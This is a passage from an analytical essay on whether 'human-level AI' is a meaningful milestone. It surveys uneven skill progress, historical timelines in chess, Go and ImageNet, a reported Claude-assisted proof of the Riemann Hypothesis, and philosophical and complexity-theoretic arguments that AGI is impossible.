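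Fast progress doesn't have the same effect. If every skill improves at the same rate, the AI's lead in translation when it matches the plumber is always eight doublings, however fast progress is, because that was the difference between the two gaps at the start. At ten doublings a year, it would match translators after about ten weeks and plumbers after a year. A forecaster who had named that year would feel vindicated, since the AI reached human level in all three skills within it, but by the time it matched the plumber it would be 256 times as productive as a translator. So an AI could reach human level in every skill within a short period without ever being at human level in all of them at once.

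Real skills don't all keep doubling, either. A draughts program that never loses can't improve much further, whereas multiplication has almost no ceiling, and machines do it billions of times faster than people. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that computers beat us by less at chess than at multiplication because chess depends partly on recognising strategic patterns, which some human brains do quite well, and partly on searching through thousands of lines of play, which they don't. If that's right, machines' lead will be largest in the skills for which evolution prepared us least.

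### Minds that can't be ranked

The calculation depended on being able to put each skill on a scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that those scales can be combined into a single measure. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence has no single dimension. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways.

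Kelly also makes the stronger claim that engineers can never optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will always lose to specialists. He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution, which together beat people at every physical feat, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. If the comparison holds, no single system will ever reach year 10 in the example.

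I don't think the comparison holds, at least not for software. A forklift that could also sprint and thread a needle would be impractical, but a program can easily add specialist skills by passing a sum to a calculator or a chess position to a chess engine. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-4 and GPT-5 also show little sign of a trade-off between skills. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten domains, stayed the same in three, and fell in none. A trade-off might still appear closer to the limits of what is possible.

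Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a system could be ahead of humans on all of them. A professional tennis player serves, volleys and runs better than a beginner, and we can see this without a single scale for tennis ability. Kelly's objection therefore works against defining the milestone as "level with humans", but not against defining it as "at least as good as humans at everything".

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) compare intelligence to a mountain with no definite summit or three-quarter mark. On an ordinary mountain, every climber who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, whichever path they take. If intelligence were like height, an AI on its way above us would likewise have to pass our level, though perhaps with different strengths. But one reasonable formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while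 another, equally reasonable, gives a very different number. The comparison between the translator and the plumber depended on the choice of weights in the same way.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes within the same task. Their main example is image recognition, where researchers can make a program misidentify a photograph with changes too slight for people to notice. They think it's a mistake to conclude from this that such programs are nowhere near human level, just as it would be to dismiss human vision because optical illusions fool us. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

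They expect AI to become very capable without ever being humanlike overall. This prediction about future engineering rests partly on the fact that AI works differently from a brain. Aeroplanes also work differently from birds, and the difference still shows after more than a century. But nobody has tried very hard to make aeroplanes birdlike, whereas AI companies do try to remove their models' weaknesses.

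### How long machines take to cross the human range

Even within one task, human level is a range, because people differ so much in skill. A chess program that beats beginners and loses to champions is at human level in an ordinary sense. How long a machine stays at human level depends on how wide that range is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, thinks the range of human intelligence is tiny. His essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday one runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The one he thinks we need for AI puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, with the two humans close together, and continues to the right. Bostrom used the same picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). The usual argument is that human brains are almost identical in design, so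 the step from a dull one to a brilliant one should be small for an engineer. If so, an AI would go from worse than nearly everyone to better than everyone before people had time to get used to it.

AI Impacts tested this against history.

| Task | Machines reach ordinary human level | Machines reach best human level | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
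| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures skill by Elo ratings, which rise when players win and fall when they lose. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, probably played at about 800, though the book that gives this figure cites no source. The date when programs passed the best human players is more certain. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above Garry Kasparov's 2,851, the highest rating any person had reached by then. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov because one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall.

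Programs kept improving after that. By July 2020 the best had a rating of 3,558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. On the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind expects to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{676/400}} \approx 0.02$$

per game, or two points from a hundred games. Computers and people mostly earn their ratings against their own kind, so this is only a rough comparison.

The start dates for the other board games are also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies on a guess about how good Arthur Samuel's program was in 1956, based partly on a story that showing it to IBM's shareholders raised the share price by fifteen points. Chinook, the program that marks the end of the crossing, never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after they had drawn six games. Grace (2020), in *Time for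 AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses for the 1980s, because Go programs rarely played in human tournaments. These doubts could move the dates by several years, but the crossings would still have taken decades. StarCraft, a strategy video game, took about twenty years from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. The task was to name what a photograph showed, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its ordinary human level on five staff members and friends, whose median error rate was 19%. A program passed that level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. In 2015 another reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of the best trained person on record. But the trained level came from only two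 people, and nobody competes at labelling photographs for a living. If thousands had practised from childhood, as chess players do, AI might have taken longer to pass the best of them.

### What the histories can't settle

Most of the slow cases are board games, and AI Impacts admits that other tasks may differ. Its evidence for a wide human range also includes comparisons between people. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study of research laboratories, in which the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100.

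AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* calls it wrong to infer from the similarity of human brains that the range of human ability is narrow. Every generation has new harmful mutations, and some make brains work less well, which produces differences between people whether or not brains are easy to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better. Two brains can therefore have almost the same design but perform very differently, and we can infer little from that difference about how hard it would be to build the better one.

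Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, is more open to general AI moving faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. At that rate, going from a beginner to Carlsen would take about seven doublings, compared with 35 to 69 at the chess programs' rate. She regards the estimate as suggestive at best, and the conversion from intelligence to Elo points comes from a book that doesn't justify it.

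A commenter on her essay raised what I think is a better objection. Chess champions differ from beginners in training as well as intelligence, and the gap in their skill may come mostly from training. The range of general intelligence could then be narrow even though the range of chess skill is wide. Companies now build general models and give them much less practice at any one task, so we may learn little about them from decades of progress in specialised chess programs.

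Scott Alexander weighed the two sides in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Go programs had gone from never winning a professional game to being the overwhelming world champion in six months, which looks like Yudkowsky's picture. But Alexander found Grace's evidence for gradual progress over the longer period very convincing. Both descriptions of Go are accurate, because progress can be gradual over a long period and still be fast at the end.

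The width of the human range also affects the argument about uneven skills. Suppose the imaginary AI reaches the level of an ordinary translator, bookkeeper and plumber in years 2, 4 and 10, as before, but then takes another 40 years in each job to pass the best human. From year 10 to year 42 it is within the human range in all three jobs. If it takes only another 3 years, it passes the best translator in year 5 and the best bookkeeper in year 7, before it matches an ordinary plumber in year 10, so it is never within the human range in all three jobs at once.

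If the range of human ability is wide, human-level AI is a real condition, but it lasts for decades and has no obvious date. If the range is narrow and AI crosses it at different times in different skills, no system is ever at human level. Human-level AI is close to a single event only if the range is narrow and AI crosses it in different skills at about the same time.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

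The most dramatic recent evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in the field, with the company's model, Claude.

The problem concerns the zeta function, which starts from the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

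and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself makes no sense. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the easy cases $s = -2, -4, -6$ and so on, every $s$ that makes the function zero has real part $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If he was right, the prime numbers thin out very regularly, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given size with the smallest error anyone could hope for.

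Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean code than humans had ever written.

A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had full confidence in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge couldn't have slipped in an easier one. Dozens of people compiled his code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument,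 provided that standard set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published a record of his checks. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that he found the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalization of the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions that mathematicians have proposed.

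On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. The listing reflects the institute's rules, not doubt about the code. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, expects the journey from the announcement to real understanding to be long and difficult.

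### How much of it was Claude

The checks establish that the theorem is true, but they don't show who thought of what. For that we have Alpöge's account. He says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him. Among other contributions, he credits Claude with suggesting the length of a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. He also admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), and told readers that he was publishing the argument before he had mastered the area around it.

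Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he made his announcement the day after it went public. That gives him a reason to give Claude too much credit, but it would be odd for a mathematician to understate his own part in a proof like this one. His admission that he hasn't mastered all the mathematics is also hard to explain unless Claude did much of it. It seems fair to say that Claude did work at the level of the best human mathematicians, and that nobody has shown it could have done so without one of them choosing the direction.

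Claude may not have gone beyond the human range, either. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, a human will have proved the same theorem at about the same time as Claude.

The speed of progress is more striking. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* commented that the famous problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Three months later, the problem had a solution. According to Understanding AI, no language model had solved even a somewhat famous problem until exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement. In 2023, GPT-4 scored only four out of ten in mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues'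 scale, where ten matches a well-educated adult. Language models therefore went from below that level to taking a large part in this proof in less than four years, while chess programs needed 49 years for a comparable improvement.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the human range is narrow, but companies also spent far more on these models than anybody ever spent on chess programs, and fast progress can make a wide range look narrow. Mathematics also suits current training methods, because a computer can check a proof and reward the model without a human marking it. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such progress won't spread much beyond mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in those fields but still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding.

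### LeCun's reply

Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November in a post reproduced by NDTV (2026). He pointed out that we still don't have level-5 self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and the companies have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel had used almost the same phrase nine months earlier.

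His statement about cars is correct but depends heavily on the term "level-5". Engineers grade self-driving from 0 to 5. A level-4 car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, while a level-5 car can drive anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried paying passengers in level-4 cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. In 2025 its researchers reported that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The figures are the company's own and come from places where it chose to operate. They suggest that driving ability is uneven in the same way as intelligence, with machines safer than people on some streets and unable to drive at all on others.

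One person who replied to LeCun made roughly this point, saying that superhuman self-driving cars were already taking customers. Another objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, since a teenager arrives at the first lesson knowing what a pedestrian is and how one is likely to behave. But a car company can give its software plenty of general knowledge too, and LeCun is comparing how quickly learners pick up a new skill, not how well they eventually perform.

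The claim about robots looks stronger. AI Impacts cites an old estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that robotic grasping had come less than one percent of the way to human level in twenty years. Even if robots have improved enormously since then, they started very far from human level, as plumbing did in the example.

None of this counts against the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If superintelligence means being better than people at practically everything, as Bostrom defines it, LeCun is right that it hasn't arrived. But a critic who won't take machines seriously until they can drive everywhere and tidy a kitchen will have overlooked that proof.

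### Whether the unevenness will shrink

The best reply to Grace's argument is that AI's weakest skills may improve fastest. Companies have good reason to work on what their models do worst, because one missing skill can keep a model out of a whole job. Another of LeCun's critics said that he sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", a weakness that had looked fundamental to some of them. If companies keep finding and fixing the worst failures, AI will reach human level in different skills at more similar times than the original gaps suggest.

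The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues allow a rough test of whether AI skills are becoming more even, though only up to 2025. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains and GPT-5 in only one, so several of the weakest areas improved. The spread of scores around the average (the standard deviation) rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1. But the average itself rose from 2.7 to 5.7, so the spread nearly halved relative to the average. Whether the unevenness shrank therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or relative to the average.

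Both figures also leave out any ability above human level, because no domain can score more than ten. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, and a model that could prove the Riemann Hypothesis by itself would get the same ten. As models improve, their domain scores on a capped scale will bunch together at the top, so their skills will look more even while their leads over people in different domains continue to grow apart.

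## Arguments that human-level AI cannot be reached

Some philosophers and scientists argue that AI will never acquire every human skill, even unevenly over time, which would make human-level AI a mirage in roughly Lighthill's sense. They disagree about the obstacle. A few of their arguments apply to all machines, some to digital computers, and others to machines that learn from data. The narrowest apply only to today's language models and leave open the possibility that a different design could succeed.

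### Souls and Gödel's theorem

Arguing that no possible machine could reach human level is hard, because brains appear to be physical objects and already do what humans can do. The theological objection, which Alan Turing described in 1950, avoids this difficulty by holding that thinking needs a soul and that God gave souls to people but not to machines. But most definitions of human-level AI concern performance, so even someone who accepts both premises would have to show that a machine without a soul couldn't do every job as well as people.

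Roger Penrose's argument applies only to digital computers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose thinks a human mathematician can see that this statement is true and so can't be following such rules. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that Penrose allows that the brain may compute in some other way, which leaves room for a machine that uses the same physics.

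The weakest step in the argument from Gödel's theorem is the claim that a mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true. The statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as a brain's. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so their rules, if they follow any, may be inconsistent.

### Skills that nobody can put into rules

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant. He wrote a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which the leaders of RAND's AI project thought was nonsense and didn't want to publish. It became the most requested report in RAND's history, according to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020).

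Dreyfus argued that much of human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to state it. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by turning the handlebars towards the side they are falling to. The philosopher Michael Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it wouldn't help them ride. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought all expertise was partly like this. In their account, beginners follow explicit rules that experts no longer use. Experts who try to explain what they do fall back to a lower level of skill, so a program written from their explanations would have only that lower level.

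The argument also depends on the premise that a computer can only use knowledge somebody has stated. This was true of the expert systems of Dreyfus's time, but a neural network learns from examples. Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts that Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert Go players often can't say more about a strong position than that it has "good shape".

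Fjelland also relies on another of Dreyfus's arguments, that computers are not in the world. Go is an idealised setting with fixed rules, whereas people learn what a chair or a hammer is by growing up in a culture that uses them. People also learn what causes what by interfering with things, which Fjelland thinks computers can't do. His example is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies with 90% accuracy but had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the researchers had deliberately trained a bad program to see whether people would notice.

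The claim that computers can't interfere with the world is the weakest part of this argument. A robot can push a cup off a table, and a program that runs some code, reads the error message and tries again is learning from the effects of its own actions. Fjelland concludes that computers will never have human-like intelligence as long as they don't grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world, but he doesn't show that engineers could never build a machine that did these things. It is also unclear how much of an upbringing a machine would need if it had read most of what people have written about their own.

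### Whether early successes are progress

Dreyfus also accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", in which they got a program to do a simple version of a task and then counted this as a step on a continuous path to human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

IBM's Watson, for example, beat the two best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, winning more than three times as much money as either. IBM then announced that Watson would become a medical super-doctor. Fjelland reports that IBM closed some of the medical projects, that others failed spectacularly, and that the surviving products were assistants for routine tasks.

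Dreyfus's objection is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from a single success, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is out of reach. It is also weaker when the success is broad. GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4 across most of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains looks much more like progress towards general ability than winning a quiz does. Dreyfus could reply that GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage shows where this kind of progress stops.

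In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists four fallacies that AI researchers tend to commit, starting with the first-step fallacy. The second is assuming that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. The third is naming programs and tests after human abilities, which makes a high score on a "reading comprehension" test sound like comprehension. The fourth is treating intelligence as something that happens entirely in the brain, when it may depend on having a body, emotions and a social life.

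Mitchell was explaining why researchers are repeatedly overconfident, and she didn't argue that they will fail. Her four points fit the missed deadlines of Simon and Minsky and the strange order in which AI has acquired its skills, with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis arriving before a robot that can tidy a kitchen. Someone could accept all four and still expect human-level AI, only later than enthusiasts do.

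### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised in 2025) that computers can't have AGI. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, they reason that engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence. That system is complex, and they hold that nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough for a computer to emulate it.

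"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon (2023) counts seven features of complex systems in the book's account. For example, a complex system has a reliable source of energy that stops it from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing, and tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put most of the weight on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once. They borrow an example of a process that isn't. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, since

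$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But the average over many cases is a poor guide to any one of them. If a single gambler wins half the time, their money is multiplied by $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$ per round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average because a few win enormous amounts, while the typical gambler has 52 cents.

Machine learning relies on the future resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing situations unlike earlier ones, so a program that did well on past data is not guaranteed to do well later.

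That much is plausible, but a lack of guarantees doesn't make success impossible, and people have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system copes without a complete model of its surroundings. To exclude computers, they must also claim that only a faithful model of the human system could do the same. This is the weakest step in their argument, because machines often match a human ability without modelling the human, as calculators do with arithmetic.

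Critics have also replied that the brain is a physical system and that computers can in principle simulate any physical system, as the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, answer that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They are surely right about the measurement. But they also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would fail to predict an open environment. This seems irrelevant, because a competent adult can't predict an open environment either, and an exact simulation of that adult could do what the adult can do.

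*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) concludes that the book shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. Smith takes a similar position in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), where he says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. He doesn't expect such a revolution, but "never" is a stronger claim than his comparison supports.

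### The Ingenia theorem

The most precise argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a human-like program exists in principle, but they claim to prove that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She has perfect data on human behaviour and any learning method, present or future. Her data are pairs, each consisting of a situation $s$ and something a human did in it, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each situation is a string of $n$ ones and zeros, and each behaviour is a shorter string. In every situation, $h$ of the $b$ possible behaviours are human-like. Ingenia has to find an algorithm, no longer than some limit, such that

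$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation, and $h/b$ is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. If four of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, $h/b$ is about 0.39%.

The last term, $\epsilon(n)$, is how much better than chance the algorithm has to be. It only has to be at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ once $n$ is large. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 2$, that is one in a million, so if chance is 0.3906%, an algorithm that was human-like 0.3907% of the time would pass. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible in the same sense.

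Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and claim that it is intractable, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. When $n$ is 1,000, a task that takes $n^2$ steps needs a million, which a computer handles instantly, while a task that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{301}$, far more than any computer could perform.

Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and is promised that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true.

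1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

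Hirahara showed that a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would also give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This rules out a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance only if some problems in NP have no fast method, even on computers that make random choices. Most computer scientists believe this is true, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to parts of human thought, such as language and perception. They also say that engineers can't avoid this problem by building the parts separately, because there would be no tractable way to combine them.

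### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the flaw is in step 2. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof $\mathcal{D}$ is any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Ingenia's method might work on human behaviour but fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction.

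The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. It does not follow that no method can learn human behaviour, because a method could do that without being able to learn every such pattern.

Guerzhoy points out that the proof never uses any fact about people, so it would apply equally to ImageNet, a photograph-labelling task that programs have already learned, and even to telling dark pictures from bright ones. Since programs learn these tasks easily, the proof can't show that a particular task is hard.

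Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and sentences mostly follow grammar. Some learning methods are good at finding particular kinds of structure. Networks that check every part of a picture for the same small patterns learn from photographs easily, but they would be useless on data scrambled by a good cipher. A sound proof that AI cannot learn human behaviour would have to define that behaviour mathematically and then show that no learning method is well enough suited to its structure.

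Guerzhoy considers whether human behaviour might include the hard cases, since people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper. For example, someone could encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no program could learn to predict the result. But this is hardly an interesting failure, because no other human could predict the result either.

The closest van Rooij and colleagues have come to answering is van Rooij's earlier point, made online, that the proof allows only distributions a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows strings of gibberish that no human would ever produce. He argues only that nobody has proved AGI impossible, not that it is possible.

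The theorem's low standard also weakens the paper's claim that existing systems fail to do even slightly better than chance. A language model learns by predicting the next word that a person wrote, and it picks a plausible word far more often than a random choice from its vocabulary would. This contradicts the claim about existing systems, at least for writing, but not the theorem itself, which is about what happens as situations grow without limit.

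In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy raises a more general difficulty for arguments of this type. If a physical process can't feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, it is hard to explain how the Earth produced us. Either the unproven assumption about NP is false, or we are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. This objection isn't decisive, because evolution had billions of years and only had to succeed once, but it makes an argument from intractability harder to believe.

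### Critics of today's language models

The best-known current critics don't think human-level AI is impossible. According to a 2025 New York Times report, relayed in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, many scientists thought AGI needed a new idea beyond current neural networks. They accepted that the idea could arrive tomorrow, but said the industry would then need years to develop it.

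Yann LeCun thinks the missing idea is a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict what its actions will do. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on such models. Guerzhoy reads his argument as one about learning, since a large enough network could represent a world model and the question is whether it can learn one from text. That is the step LeCun would need to prove. He has also argued that a language model is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each word has a probability $e$ of being a mistake, the chance that an answer of $n$ words contains none is

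$$(1-e)^n$$

If a model makes one mistake per thousand words, a 10,000-word answer would be free of mistakes about once in 22,000 attempts. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never goes back to correct them. Current models often do go back, especially when they can run code or use a proof checker.

Gary Marcus argues that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". That forecast was wrong, as models have improved enormously since then, but his main argument has held up better. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a neural network with Lean, a symbolic system that checks proofs. Marcus can cite such systems as evidence that the field is moving his way.

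Critics have lost several more specific predictions:

- In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He insisted that he had only been describing the programs of the day.
- In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and found that it couldn't finish the sum. They argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. Guerzhoy notes that GPT-3, which came out the same year, overturned this.
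- In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year.
- In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two colleagues suggested that these programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Language models now explain the sentence correctly.

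A correct answer to a question that a critic has published proves little, because the question may have been in the model's training data. Correct answers to new questions of the same type are better evidence, and models have given many of those too.

LeCun's claims about driving and robots have lasted better. The predictions that failed were mostly about what a model could learn from text or calculation, so their failure is weak evidence about how long his claims about physical skill will last.

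### What would refute an impossibility claim

The claim that no machine will ever match humans covers everything people can do, including things nobody has thought to test, so a critic can accept any benchmark score and point to what the benchmark left out. Scores can also mislead. Landgrebe and Smith cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models had scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding that several models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, although Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder.

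The evidence from OpenAI's audit is mixed. OpenAI examined 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some had tests that rejected correct answers, which would have made the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

If no benchmark can refute an impossibility claim, its defenders have to say what could. Otherwise they can explain away every success, and the claim predicts nothing. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to doing this when they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. By that rule, if a machine passed every test, we could conclude only that the tests were too easy.

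Landgrebe and Smith do better by predicting that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests with material absent from their training, because they can't cope with sequences they haven't seen. They published this prediction on 9 October 2026, and six weeks later Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude can't have found the finished proof in its training data, because nobody had written one. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has explicit rules and that they meant open-ended situations like conversation or running a household. That would be consistent with their book, but then they should name a conversational or household task they expect machines to fail at.

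In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not manage at least three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027.

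## What forecasts of the date measure

Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus can settle their bet because they agreed on ten tasks and a deadline. Forecasts of human-level AI are rarely that specific, but they usually reach the public as a single year, such as 2047. That year depends on the wording of the question, who answered it and how an analyst combined the answers.
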